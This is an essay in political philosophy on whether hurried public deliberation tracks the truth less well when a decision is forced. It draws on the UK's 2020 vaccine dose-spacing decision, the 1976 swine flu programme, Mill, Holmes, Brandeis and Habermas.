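# Does faster public deliberation track the truth less well when a decision is forced?

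## What it means to track the truth by a deadline

Public deliberation is the open exchange of reasons and evidence among people who must live with a common decision. John Stuart Mill and later the American judge Louis Brandeis made famous the argument that deliberation is valuable because free criticism exposes mistakes, so a society that permits it will tend to hold truer beliefs over time. But governments often have to act before the critics have finished. Whether deliberation still finds right answers under that constraint is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one, and both parts require distinguishing some terms that people often confuse.

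A decision that British health officials faced at the end of December 2020 illustrates most of these terms. COVID-19 cases were rising quickly, a new variant was spreading, and the country had two authorised vaccines but too little of either. Pfizer and BioNTech had tested theirs as two doses three weeks apart. The health service could keep to that schedule or postpone second doses to give more people a first one. On 30 December the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), the expert body that advises the government on vaccines, recommended prioritising first doses and allowing up to 12 weeks between the two.

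The Department of Health and Social Care's *Optimising the COVID-19 vaccination programme for maximum short-term impact* (2021) sets out the committee's reasoning. Between the first and second doses, the Pfizer vaccine had prevented 52.4% of cases (95% confidence interval 29.5% to 68.4%). But most of the cases among vaccinated people occurred soon after the injection, and when the committee looked only at days 15 to 21, the estimate rose to 89% (interval 52% to 97%).

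A rough calculation shows why the choice of days mattered so much. Two doses gave about 95% protection, so a hundred doses could protect 50 people at that level or give 100 people the protection of a single dose. Spreading the doses gives more total protection if one dose is more than 47.5% effective. The whole interval for days 15 to 21 is above 47.5%, while the interval for the full period between doses includes values on both sides. This calculation ignores waning immunity, transmission and differences between patients. Critics writing in The BMJ's *Covid-19 vaccines* (2021) objected that the new schedule rested on an assumption rather than trial data. Their objection was reasonable, because a trial that gives the second dose on day 21 provides very little evidence about how well one dose protects in week ten. The committee relied on experience with other vaccines to judge that later protection.

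Another month would have brought better evidence, because doctors could have followed the people who had their first injection in December. But the ministry could not put off the choice for a month, because keeping the existing schedule was also a decision, and it would lead to avoidable deaths if it was the wrong one. Supporters of the change argued in *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* (The BMJ, 2021) that every second dose left one fewer for somebody with no protection at all. Using death rates among the over-80s in the first wave, they estimated that every 260 to 330 first doses would prevent one death.

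A forced decision is a choice that falls due at a set time, where failing to choose is itself a choice with consequences. The idea goes back at least to the American philosopher William James, whose 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* called an option forced when "there is no standing place outside of the alternative". Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. James thought that scientists could nearly always safely wait for evidence, whereas law courts must decide on the best evidence they can get at the time. He was defending religious belief, but a ministry that has to act by a deadline does not have to be convinced that it is right. Officials can lengthen the gap between doses while still unsure that one dose lasts 12 weeks, and the argument can continue after the order has gone out.

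In this case most of the public argument came afterwards. A small committee gave its advice, and doctors and manufacturers disputed it over the following days.

### Being right and tracking the truth

A procedure tracks the truth if it tends to give the right answer and would have given a different answer if the facts had been different. The second condition excludes luck, and an earlier vaccine decision shows why it is needed. In February 1976, a new strain of swine influenza infected more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The United States set out to vaccinate its whole population. The World Health Organization recommended "wait and see", and the pandemic never came.

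The WHO's advice turned out well, but this doesn't show that the WHO had the better procedure. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the "Lessons" of 1976* (2010) attributes the recommendation to member states' limited capacity to make one kind of vaccine and to worry about the premature use of another. Neither consideration has much to do with whether a pandemic was coming, so the WHO would probably have given the same advice if one had been. The JCVI's advice looks more responsive to the truth, since it rested on estimates of efficacy, and a much lower estimate would presumably have led the committee to different advice. One case cannot establish a tendency in either direction.

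Calling an answer right requires an independent standard, meaning a measure of correctness that does not depend on the procedure used to reach the answer. Without one, "the committee decided correctly" could mean only that the committee followed its own rules. Epistemic democrats need such a standard because they justify democratic procedures partly by the tendency of those procedures to find right answers. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, describe the epistemic worth of deliberation as its ability to track such a standard.

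In politics, factual forecasts fill this role most easily. For example, hospital admissions next month will either pass a given number or they will not. The consequences of a policy can also fill it, although judging them means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Agreed goals can too. If nearly everyone wants fewer deaths, one dosing schedule serves that goal better than the other, even while nobody knows which.

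Many political questions seem to have no true answer. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, whom Estlund and Landemore quote, thinks democracy must be largely occupied with questions that are "not plausibly truth-apt", meaning that their answers are neither true nor false. Estlund and Landemore object that such wholesale scepticism would also leave no answer to whether a society should respect legal rights or wage wars of conquest. This is a fair objection to wholesale scepticism, but one can doubt that every budget has a correct answer without doubting that conquest is wrong. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* (Peter 2016) raises a narrower difficulty that seems to me harder to dismiss.

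One prominent argument for the wisdom of large, diverse groups appears to work only for solving problems and making predictions, and many democratic decisions seem to involve neither.

The usual reply is that disputes about values often depend on disputes about facts. The vaccine dispute is a good example, since both camps wanted to save lives but disagreed about how long one dose would protect people. But suppose a patient accepted a first dose on the promise of a second in three weeks. A trial could not settle whether that promise gives the patient a claim to the second dose over a stranger who has had none. Evidence about accuracy bears only on the factual part of such a decision.

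Another objection, which Estlund and Landemore trace to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is that nobody could check a procedure's answers without already having the right ones, which would make the procedure unnecessary. This is much less of a problem when a decision has a deadline, because knowledge that is missing on the day may become available later. Keeling, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting*, reassessed the 12-week gap using a mathematical model of the epidemic in England and found it highly beneficial. Their finding doesn't depend on the JCVI's procedure, but it does depend on a simulation of what would have happened if England had kept the shorter gap.

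Researchers who study deliberation often measure something other than accuracy, such as how much participants learned or how respectfully they argued. These are useful proxies, but a respectful and well-informed group can still be wrong. A pragmatist tradition, which Peter traces from John Dewey to Elizabeth Anderson, treats experimental inquiry as part of what makes a decision good, as well as a way to reach one. On that view, cutting deliberation short may be a loss even when the answer is the same, and no test of accuracy will detect that loss.

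### Four meanings of "faster"

People who complain that politics has become too fast may mean any of four changes. The pace of deliberation is how fast people exchange arguments and evidence. It resembles what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the pace of life in *What Is Social Acceleration?* (2013), which he measures in episodes of action or experience per unit of time. Duration is how long the exchange lasts before somebody makes the decision. Pace multiplied by duration gives the total amount exchanged, so a group that airs ten arguments an hour for six hours gets through 60, as does a group that airs twenty an hour for three.

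A higher pace does not necessarily make up for a shorter duration. Some evidence only becomes available later. In December 2020, the JCVI's members could not have learned how well people were protected 12 weeks after a December injection, however fast they talked. People may also need time away from an argument to think it over, and hearing new ones twice as fast does not obviously help with that.

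A decision can also be faster because fewer people take part. Saward (2015), in *Agency, Design and 'Slow Democracy'*, observes that dictators can act quickly because they need not consult many others, and that highly centralised democracies gain speed for a similar reason. The debate might then keep its pace and length, but without anyone raising the objection that would have changed the result.

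The remaining change is to later correction, the chance to find and undo an error after the decision. A government can save time by dropping a pilot project or a scheduled review, or by committing to something it cannot reverse. The British dosing policy left considerable room for correction. When the Delta variant spread in spring 2021, the JCVI advised bringing second doses forward from 12 weeks to 8 where supply allowed. The American programme of 1976 left less. Officials halted the injections that December after monitoring found an apparent excess of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, among vaccinated people. By then more than 40 million people had received an injection, which could not be undone.

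In "Time and Democratic Deliberation", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Time and Politics*, Corrado Fumagalli (2022) argues that deliberative democrats have mostly treated time as a background variable. Their critics have pointed out how badly deliberation fits an accelerating society, but in his view they have conflated claims about pace with claims about duration. Deliberation can be slow without being inconclusive, as when a jury takes three weeks to return a unanimous verdict, or inconclusive without being slow, as when a televised debate ends after an hour with nothing settled.

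Fumagalli then defends inconclusiveness by appealing to fallibilism, the view that any of our beliefs might be mistaken. If he is right to read fallibilism as a claim about inquiry over time, a debate without a final verdict need not have failed, because it leaves people able to revise what they decided. This defense is more persuasive when decisions are reversible than when someone must choose on a fixed day between options that nobody can undo. Fumagalli's *When Do They Speak?* argues that legitimate decisions under disagreement need procedures that include affected interests both before and after the vote. The period after the vote also matters for accuracy, because that is when people can correct mistakes.

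### Where deadlines come from

Whether people could get more time depends on what sets the deadline. Events set some deadlines, as they did for the 1976 swine flu vaccine. Vaccine makers grew influenza virus in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar (2006), two insiders, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the industry would normally have slaughtered its roosters at that point, and could not then have resumed production for several months. The approaching influenza season also limited the time available.

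A deadline set by events, such as the coming of winter, can't be postponed, but it may apply to only some steps of a decision. The roosters required a prompt decision only on whether to manufacture vaccine, but the government also decided to vaccinate people. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and stockpiling it, which would have given scientists more time to watch for further cases before anyone decided on injections. According to Sencer and Millar, officials didn't wait because they feared that once the virus had spread, no vaccination campaign could keep up with it.

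Law sets other deadlines, such as electoral terms, parliamentary timetables and the dates on which powers expire. People can change these rules, though often only slowly. Saward points out that designers of institutions can also build in delay, through committee scrutiny, pauses for public comment or referendums in several stages.

Rivals are a third source of deadlines. A government that wants to debate a purchase of scarce vaccine for another month may find that other governments have bought the stock, and firms and armies face similar pressure. One side cannot safely move such a deadline alone, but rivals could move it together if each had some assurance that the others would wait too. A deadline also may not be real, since politicians have some control over how urgent a matter appears. Saward describes a mayor who promises immediate action in public while consulting carefully behind the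 scenes, and it is just as easy to imagine one who promises careful consultation in public while acting immediately behind the scenes.

### Two rival answers

One view is that haste in itself makes deliberation less accurate, because deliberation by its nature takes time and suffers when rushed. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* takes this position, arguing that democracy slows decisions down so that citizens can debate, parliaments can oversee and courts can review. The political theorists Sheldon Wolin and William Scheuerman have expressed related worries, as has Rosa, who writes that acceleration elsewhere in society "decreases the time given to politics to decide an issue".

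The competing answer is that haste does harm only under particular conditions. Saward's reply to the theorists of acceleration is "It all depends." States can easily regulate some fast-moving matters but have failed to regulate slow ones such as global warming. Saward is writing about the capacity to govern, but the same reply could also apply to accuracy. Perhaps a short debate does little damage when the participants already hold the relevant evidence between them, but a great deal when they all rely on one mistaken source.

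These answers predict different things. If haste itself is harmful, shortening a debate should lower its accuracy even when the participants, the evidence and the chances of later correction stay the same. If haste is harmful only under some conditions, the loss should shrink or vanish in others, and we should be able to say which. Theory alone will not decide between the two answers. In *SLOMODEMO proposal*, a research proposal on the subject, van Kersbergen calls the literature on acceleration and democracy "too theoretical and speculative" to have inspired solid empirical work. This is a reasonable criticism of writers who seldom specify which kind of speed they mean, though funding applicants have an incentive to find gaps in the literature.

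A hurried debate can be less accurate than a long one and still be the better way to decide, because delay can do harm. If the British government had waited until February 2021, it would almost certainly have known more about single doses and might have made a better-founded choice. But on the estimates its advisers were using, more people would have died in the meantime.

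## Mill, Brandeis and the time that free speech needs

Mill's classic defence of free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) is compatible with a government acting before the argument is over, as the British government did when it lengthened the gap between vaccine doses. The book's second chapter, "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", is the best-known argument that free criticism improves a society's beliefs. It also explains when people who might be wrong may act on what they believe.

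### Why a belief must stay open to challenge

Mill's argument starts from fallibility. Any person may be mistaken, and so may a whole age, since every age has held opinions that later ones found absurd. Most people accept this in general but exempt the opinions they feel surest of, or those that everyone around them shares. Mill remarks that the same causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made them a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

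Human affairs are in a much better state than that alone would lead us to expect. Mill's explanation is that people can correct their errors through discussion and experience together. Experience alone is not enough, because very few facts are clear without interpretation. In the Pfizer trial, for example, people had to argue over which days to count before its records could show how well a single dose worked.

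Mill argues that human judgement is valuable only because people can set it right when it is wrong, so we may rely on it only while the means of doing so are "kept constantly at hand". This applies even to true beliefs. He says people could not be as sure of Newton's physics as they are if nobody were allowed to question it. Someone who silences a critic therefore weakens the case for his own opinion, even when it is correct, because he has removed the test that gave others a reason to rely on it.

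Mill then considers an objection. Governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be mistaken, and nobody concludes that they should do neither. The objection is that a government that is sure an opinion is dangerous may therefore act on that judgement too, and ban it. Mill answers that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent the attempt. Complete liberty to contradict an opinion is what "justifies us in assuming its truth for purposes of action". A government that levies a tax may be acting on a mistaken belief, but people remain free to argue against the tax.

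### Centuries for truth, a day for action

Mill also makes a claim about history, which involves a much longer time than his claim about action. He calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood". By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thinks the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will generally rediscover it "in the course of ages", until it reappears when circumstances allow it to survive.

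Mill is describing truth under persecution there, and one would expect it to do better without persecution. But he never promises that it will do so quickly. Even with free discussion, wrong opinions yield only "gradually" to fact and argument. He concedes that the freest discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, since they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it, and that calmer bystanders who listen to both sides are the ones who benefit. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, adds that Mill knew false beliefs could remain widespread however long free discussion went on.

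Macleod also finds Mill moving between the idea that free discussion is necessary for knowledge and the idea that it actively promotes knowledge. The difference matters when officials face a deadline, because if discussion is only necessary, they may still not know the answer after a month of it. Another month is worth waiting for only if discussion produces knowledge at a reasonable rate, and Mill does not give a rate.

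The claim about action doesn't require an official to wait for the truth to win, so long as opponents have been free to contest the opinion on which she acts. On this view, the health ministry could change the dosing schedule on 30 December even though doctors were still disputing it on the 31st, and their freedom to dispute it would be part of what entitled the ministry to act.

### What haste can take away

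However, this permission has conditions that a hurried decision may not meet. Mill requires that people have had "every opportunity for contesting" the opinion. He seems to mean more than that no law or threat stands in a critic's way. He says that facts and arguments have no effect until somebody brings them before the mind, and that truth has a chance only in so far as every side finds advocates who get a hearing. If the absence of laws and threats were enough, a free country could act on a plan minutes after announcing it, but finding advocates and hearing them takes time. Doctors were free to criticise longer gaps between doses before 30 December, but they could hardly have answered a recommendation that the committee had not yet published.

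Mill leaves some room for an incomplete search. His wise man need only know what can "at least obviously" be said against him, and a society can get only as close to the truth as is possible in its own day. One could reasonably read this to mean that an afternoon of serious criticism gives some warrant for acting and a year gives more, but Mill doesn't say how much warrant a given amount of criticism provides. He recommends that someone who has not heard the other side suspend judgement, which is little help when a decision is forced.

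The other condition is that people can still correct errors. Mill has errors of opinion in mind, which people can correct for as long as free discussion lasts. But an act may be irreversible, as one of his own examples shows. An Athenian court, which Mill thinks honestly believed the charges, condemned Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young. Later generations rejected the verdict and his philosophy flourished, but nobody could undo the execution.

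Mill tells that story as a warning against persecuting opinions, but it applies to any decision that nobody can undo. His reply to the objection about taxes and wars treats the two alike, although a parliament can repeal a bad tax and even refund the money but cannot undo a war. The freedom to criticise a decision afterwards does much less to support it if it is irreversible, so the case for hearing critics beforehand is stronger. How much stronger depends on how much would be lost by waiting and how much the ability to reverse the choice is worth, which economists sometimes calculate but Mill did not.

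Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a symposium on Mill and free speech, points out that Mill elsewhere accepted a "temporary dictatorship" in cases of "extreme exigency", provided that it was committed to restoring a free society. Turner also takes Mill's charge that censors assume their own infallibility to apply to indefinite restrictions, because censors who impose them claim to know better than the people who must decide later. If this reading is right, critics of a ban that lapses after a month need a different argument from the one Mill makes against permanent bans.

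Turner's other piece of evidence is weaker. He cites a footnote with the words "moments of panic excepted" as a sign that Mill would allow restrictions on discussion during a panic. But in that note Mill only predicts that Britain will no longer punish political discussion outside such moments. Nor does he endorse restrictions in the passage the note is attached to, where he writes that panic drives ministers and judges "from their propriety".

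### The crowd outside the corn-dealer's house

Mill's most famous limit on speech comes in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. Anyone may say in print that corn-dealers (grain merchants) starve the poor. But the law may punish a person who says this to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house, or passes it around the mob on a placard.

A natural explanation for the difference is time. Newspaper readers can see a reply the following week, before anyone has acted, while the mob may have broken down the door before the corn-dealer's friends can answer. A mob also has few of the calm bystanders on whom, in Mill's account, the good effects of argument depend.

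Mill does not mention time for a reply. His test in *On Liberty* is whether the circumstances turn the words into "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". David Brink's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, treats the example as a limit on speech that poses a "clear and present danger", a phrase from American law. Jacobson, in *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties*, denies that Mill is making an exception for dangerous opinions. On this reading, inciting a riot is an act performed with words, much like fraud or conspiracy, and the law can punish the act while leaving the opinion free.

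We can separate these explanations by changing the case. Suppose a speaker misleads a calm public meeting about a school budget ten minutes before it votes. Nobody has time to check the figures, but the speaker hasn't instigated a crime, so Mill's test gives no ground for punishment. Now suppose someone writes to a would-be assassin urging a murder next month. Others have weeks to reply, yet Mill's footnote on the killing of tyrants would allow punishment if an attempt followed and the letter had probably contributed to it. A lack of time helps to explain why mobs are dangerous, but Jacobson seems right that it isn't Mill's test. The meeting is probably the more common problem in public deliberation, and too little time can spoil its decision without giving anyone a good reason to silence the speaker.

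### Holmes and the daily wager

American judges later made time an explicit part of the argument. During the First World War, a group of Russian immigrants circulated leaflets attacking the United States for sending troops to Russia after the revolution there. One leaflet called for a general strike. The defendants were sentenced to twenty years in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1919. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote a dissent, which Brandeis joined and which is excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*.

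Like Mill, Holmes begins with the history of error. He says that people who have realised that "time has upset many fighting faiths" may come to believe that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". This claim is riskier than Mill's, because Mill treats survival under criticism as a reason for relying on an opinion, whereas Holmes makes acceptance itself the test, and acceptance changes. If time has upset faiths that once won the competition, winning it on a given day is weak evidence of truth. Holmes does not say how long ideas must compete before acceptance counts as a test of their truth.

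Holmes also accepts that people can't wait for the verdict. They must continually "wager our salvation upon some prophecy based upon imperfect knowledge". That describes a forced decision well, since a bet has to be placed before the outcome is known. Holmes concludes that people should tolerate even opinions they loathe, because the prophecy they have bet on may be wrong. He makes an exception for emergencies in which it is "immediately dangerous to leave the correction of evil counsels to time". He thinks that war increases the government's power to punish speech, and he still defends the convictions that the Court had upheld earlier that year, but he sees no such danger in what he calls "a silly leaflet by an unknown man".

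### "If there be time"

Eight years later Brandeis turned Holmes's exception into something closer to a rule. Anita Whitney had attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party, and California convicted her under a law against joining groups that advocated crime or violence to bring about political change. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Brandeis agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, which appear in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California (1927)*.

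Brandeis wrote that a danger from speech is clear and present only if it may strike "before there is opportunity for full discussion". If there is time to expose the falsehoods, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". The harm must also be serious. He doubted that a state could make it a felony to join a society that taught a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland, even if somebody was about to trespass.

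This rule compares the time until the harm, *h*, with the time that full discussion needs, *d*. If *h* is longer than *d*, the government has to answer the speaker. If *h* is shorter, the government may restrict the speech, but only if the harm is serious and there is reason to expect people to act on the words at once. Suppose a rumour blames a town's waterworks for an outbreak of illness, and engineers need two days to show that the water is safe. If an angry crowd plans to attack the works in a week, the council should test the water and publish the results. If the crowd is already at the gate and a speaker is urging it on, the police may stop him.

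Oddly, the comparison implies that the more slowly a society argues, the more of its dangers will strike before discussion is complete. If the engineers needed ten days, next week's attack would come before they finished, although Brandeis's demand for immediacy might still protect the speaker today. Faster discussion should therefore leave fewer emergencies, but only if the crowd does not speed up as well. If *h* and *d* are both halved, the answer stays the same.

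Brandeis evidently thought that discussion usually has enough time. He says the American founders believed that discussion "affords ordinarily adequate protection" against harmful doctrines. He supports this empirical claim mainly by appealing to the founders' courage and confidence in reason.

In Brandeis's view, people could later challenge an official claim that there was no time to argue. California's legislature had declared its law necessary for the "immediate preservation of the public peace and safety". Brandeis treated such a declaration as a presumption that a defendant could challenge in court by showing that there had been no emergency.

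None of this helped Whitney. Brandeis let her conviction stand because she had not asked the trial court to decide whether there was a clear and present danger, and because other testimony pointed to a conspiracy to commit serious crimes. She may have had a good argument, but the time to make it had passed. Courts routinely cut off discussion this way, and they could hardly finish a case otherwise.

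The Supreme Court overruled the Whitney decision in 1969, in a case about a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally. The National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)* quotes the Court's test, which lets a state punish advocacy of force or law-breaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to succeed. The Klan leader had said that action "might have to be taken", and Teaching American History's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* explains that this conditional language fell short of an immediate call for violence.

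The Court thus kept Brandeis's requirement of imminence but left out his reason for it. A judge applying the test must consider how soon the law-breaking would come, but not necessarily how long a reply would take. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969)* notes that the Court also did not explicitly overrule *Dennis v. United States*. In that 1951 case, the Court had upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders without requiring that a revolution be imminent.

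All these tests concern when a state may silence a speaker, but a forced decision raises the question of when it may act before the speakers have finished. A lack of time can justify acting early without justifying censorship. The British ministry could not wait for a full discussion of vaccine doses, but that gave it no reason to stop doctors from objecting, since nobody expected their objections to provoke violence. If anything, haste makes later criticism more valuable, because officials have heard less of it before deciding. Complaints that dissent was sidelined during the COVID-19 pandemic therefore concern the accuracy of decisions as well as fairness.

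### Is Mill's argument chiefly about truth?

Scholars disagree about how Mill's defence of free speech works, and their answers affect what is lost when a deadline cuts debate short. Brink's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill separates two rationales. The first is that a censored opinion may be wholly or partly true, so free speech should raise the ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Brink calls this "truth-tracking", a looser use of the term than one that asks what a procedure would have concluded had the facts been different. The second is that people need to hear opposing views to justify and understand what they believe. Brink thinks the second rationale is more robust, because the first provides no objection to perfectly accurate censors who suppress only falsehoods. That is a fair philosophical point, although no real censors are that accurate.

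In Macleod's reading, truth remains central to Mill's argument, but Mill wants people to hold a true belief as "living truth", knowing its grounds and being able to answer objections. Macleod takes this kind of knowledge to be very important for Mill but only one good among several, and takes Mill to think that every practical rule has exceptions. Jacobson disagrees about the exceptions. He reads Mill as defending a right to express any opinion, which is based on humanity's long-run interests and may not be reconsidered case by case.

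Suppose the JCVI was right about the 12-week gap. Someone who trusted the committee could have come to believe this in a minute. To understand why it was true, she would have had to hear the objections, which Mill thinks people should learn from those who actually believe them. A short debate among a few well-informed people might reach the right answer and still leave most of the public with little understanding of it. On Macleod's reading, one could accept that loss if waiting would cause enough deaths. On Jacobson's reading, the ministry could also decide quickly, but no deadline would entitle it to suppress an opinion for being false or harmful.

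Neither Mill nor the two judges required a debate to end before anyone acts. Mill expected some arguments to last for centuries, and Holmes wrote that people bet on unfinished ones every year. But all three relied on there being time after a decision for critics to speak and for a government to change course. They said much less about how to choose when a decision is due and each option still has serious defenders, as both dosing schedules did in December 2020. Mill explains what entitles a government to act on an opinion that has survived criticism, but not which opinion to act on when two have survived, or who should choose between them. He left that problem to later theorists of deliberation such as Jürgen Habermas, who had to explain how a vote can interrupt an argument without ending it.

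## How Habermas and deliberative democrats deal with the need to decide

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist who died on 14 March 2026, spent much of his career asking how people who disagree can govern themselves together. Müller-Doohm (2026), in *Zum Gedenken an Jürgen Habermas*, quotes him as saying that he was moved by the question of how a fragile social life that has kept tearing apart until now could succeed. His answer relies heavily on argument, but the argument he treats as ideal never ends. Parliaments have to pass budgets by fixed dates, so he also needed to explain how a vote affects an unfinished argument.

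### An argument without a time limit

Habermas calls the ideal exchange "discourse". It starts when somebody challenges a claim that others had taken for granted, and continues as people give reasons for and against it. Jezierska (2019), in *With Habermas against Habermas. Deliberation without Consensus*, lists what participants must presuppose: everyone affected by the matter may take part, all have equal rights to speak, all are sincere, and only the "forceless force of the better argument" decides the outcome.

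Habermas uses this exchange to define when a rule is valid. Under his discourse principle, a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it, for the same reasons, as a participant in rational discourse. Suppose a town wants to ration water during a drought. If householders accept the ration because they think it is fair, and the golf club accepts it because the club expects an exemption later, they have a compromise but not a consensus in Habermas's sense.

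Such an exchange has no natural end, because someone affected by the ration may turn up late, and anybody present can say no and expect an answer. Habermas speaks of the better argument, never the best one, because a new participant or new evidence might always overturn it. A deadline also introduces a force other than argument. If the town hall closes at nine, people who want no change can win by talking until then.

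In his earlier work, Habermas wrote as if people could come close to consensus once they had overcome the practical obstacles. According to Jezierska, he later decided that a final consensus was impossible even in principle, and he dismissed it as an "entropic state" that would leave people nothing to say to one another. An official who faces a deadline and asks for another month therefore has to say what the month would add, such as the results of a trial or testimony from people who haven't yet spoken, because she can't claim that the debate will then be complete.

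Habermas knew that real debates fall short of these conditions. In *Commentary on, Cristina Lafont, Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), he acknowledges that citizens have a "limited budget of time and attention" for public affairs. He infers that only good reasons can lead such busy and diverse people to reasonable decisions and shared convictions. That seems optimistic, since people short of time may instead follow a slogan or a party leader they trust.

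### The vote as an interim result

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas treats a majority decision as the interim result of a continuing discussion. Parliament interrupts the discussion to act, and the vote records how far it has got. Julius Fröbel, a nineteenth-century German democrat, had earlier interpreted a majority decision as conditional consent, and Almeida and Costa, in *System of Social Policy in Julius Fröbel*, count this among the foundations of Habermas's theory. On this view, the minority agrees to comply without conceding that it was wrong, and may keep trying to become the majority.

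In *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law*, Trejo-Mathys borrows the political theorist Simone Chambers's distinction between deciding a question and settling it. A legislature can decide by a slim majority to make abortion legal even though fierce debate continues. The question of slavery, by contrast, is both decided and settled.

In Habermas's account, argument can continue after a decision because much of it happens outside the bodies that decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes how he divides the political public into a formal part, parliaments and courts with strict rules of debate, and an informal part, where communication is "wild" and unregulated. Parliament works to a timetable, but people in cafés and newspapers go on arguing after it votes.

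The outvoted still need a reason to comply. In his 2020 commentary, Habermas describes their position as the "temporary subjugation of minorities to rationally motivated majority decisions". "Rationally motivated" means that the majority's votes reflect reasons that people have tested in public. If they do, citizens may presume that the result is reasonable. Trejo-Mathys stresses that this is only a presumption and that a properly conducted vote can still produce a bad law. Habermas sets no minimum amount of discussion for the presumption to hold. A vote taken after ten minutes of discussion can therefore count as an interim result, but that does not make it more likely to be right.

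"Temporary" is the more demanding word. The subjugation is temporary only if the losing side can reopen the question and the community can undo what it decided. A decision can meet one of these conditions without the other. Suppose a town council votes six to five to flood a valley for a reservoir instead of rationing water. The five may campaign against the reservoir and win the next election, but by then the village in the valley will be under water. If the council instead bans the opposition's newspaper, it could repeal the ban in an afternoon, but the opposition will find it much harder to win a vote for repeal without a newspaper.

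Habermas relies largely on general elections to reopen questions. Citizens see the results of a government's actions, criticise them in public and can vote the majority out. This takes years, which is far too long for many forced decisions, including Britain's 2021 decision to shorten the gap between vaccine doses.

Reopening a question also improves accuracy only if someone has learned something since. Trejo-Mathys notes that Habermas leaves room for criticising a properly made decision mainly when its consequences differ from what people expected. People can notice the difference only if someone recorded the expectations and measured the consequences. Some decisions make this difficult. Once the valley is a reservoir, nobody can find out whether rationing would have been enough, and a policy that applies to everyone at once may leave no group for comparison.

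A deeper objection is that a theory built on consensus cannot explain majority rule. Gosepath (2001), in *Comment on Rainer Forst's "The Rule of Reasons"*, raises it against Forst, who derives democracy from each person's moral right to a justification. Gosepath argues that such a derivation relies on the possibility of consensus and neglects disagreement, the problem majority rule exists to remedy. Habermas's commentary suggests the reply that citizens need to agree only on the basic intention of their constitution, which is that they will obey only laws they give themselves. They can then disagree about everything else. This explains why the losers comply, but it gives no reason to think the majority is more likely to be right than the minority.

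Jezierska would drop consensus as the goal. She wants people to deliberate to understand one another's reasons, and then to vote if they need a decision. She ranks consensus after deliberation as the most legitimate and slowest option, a vote alone as the least legitimate and fastest, and a vote after deliberation as in between on both. She concludes that a vote after deliberation is best when legitimacy and time matter about equally.

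The ranking alone does not support that conclusion. If consensus scores 10 for legitimacy and 0 for speed, and a bare vote scores the reverse, a middle option that scores 4 on both totals 8 and loses to either. It wins only if its scores total more than 10, and people would have to try it to find out whether they do. Her comparison also leaves out accuracy, which may be what a government with a deadline most wants to know about.

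### How much time the arguments for deliberation assume

David Estlund's theory gives a reason to trust the vote. As Trejo-Mathys explains, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what justice requires, but denies that this entitles them to rule, because a system of government has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and a reasonable person may suspect that the educated have biases nobody has yet identified. Estlund favours whichever acceptable system is best at finding right answers, and he thinks that system is democracy. He thinks it does much better than choosing policies at random, above all in avoiding disasters such as famine, war and economic collapse.

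Estlund assumes that citizens deliberate before they vote and try to find the right answer, but he doesn't specify how long they need. A hurried debate might not meet even the standard of doing better than chance, because voters could easily do worse if most of them rely on the same mistaken report. A democracy's record of avoiding famines is weak evidence about how it will handle a banking panic over a weekend, since newspapers and opposition parties may have months to warn of a famine.

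Hélène Landemore makes the stronger claim that including more people in deliberation makes a group better at solving problems because they think in different ways. She draws on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which a diverse group can, under certain conditions, outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. In their model, one person finds the best solution she can, the next tries to improve it, and the group stops only when no member can improve it.

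The theorem tacitly assumes that members can take as many turns as they need. Suppose ten people each need an hour and the decision is due in three hours. The group then has to accept whatever answer it has after the third person's turn, and it might have done better to begin with its three most able members. The theorem doesn't show whether the advantage of diversity survives a deadline.

Cristina Lafont makes time an explicit premise, though chiefly in an argument about legitimacy rather than accuracy. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts*, the book on which Habermas was commenting, she argues that deliberation should track both the truth and whether a policy can be justified to the people who must obey it. Democratic control, in her account, means that governments respond to considered public opinion as it develops over time. Suppose a hundred citizens chosen by lot study the drought for a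 weekend and correctly conclude that rationing is best. Lafont would welcome their conclusion as a contribution to public debate, but she would object if the council simply imposed it, because the other residents would have to defer blindly to people they hadn't chosen and whose reasons they hadn't considered. The town would still get the right answer, but the decision would lose legitimacy.

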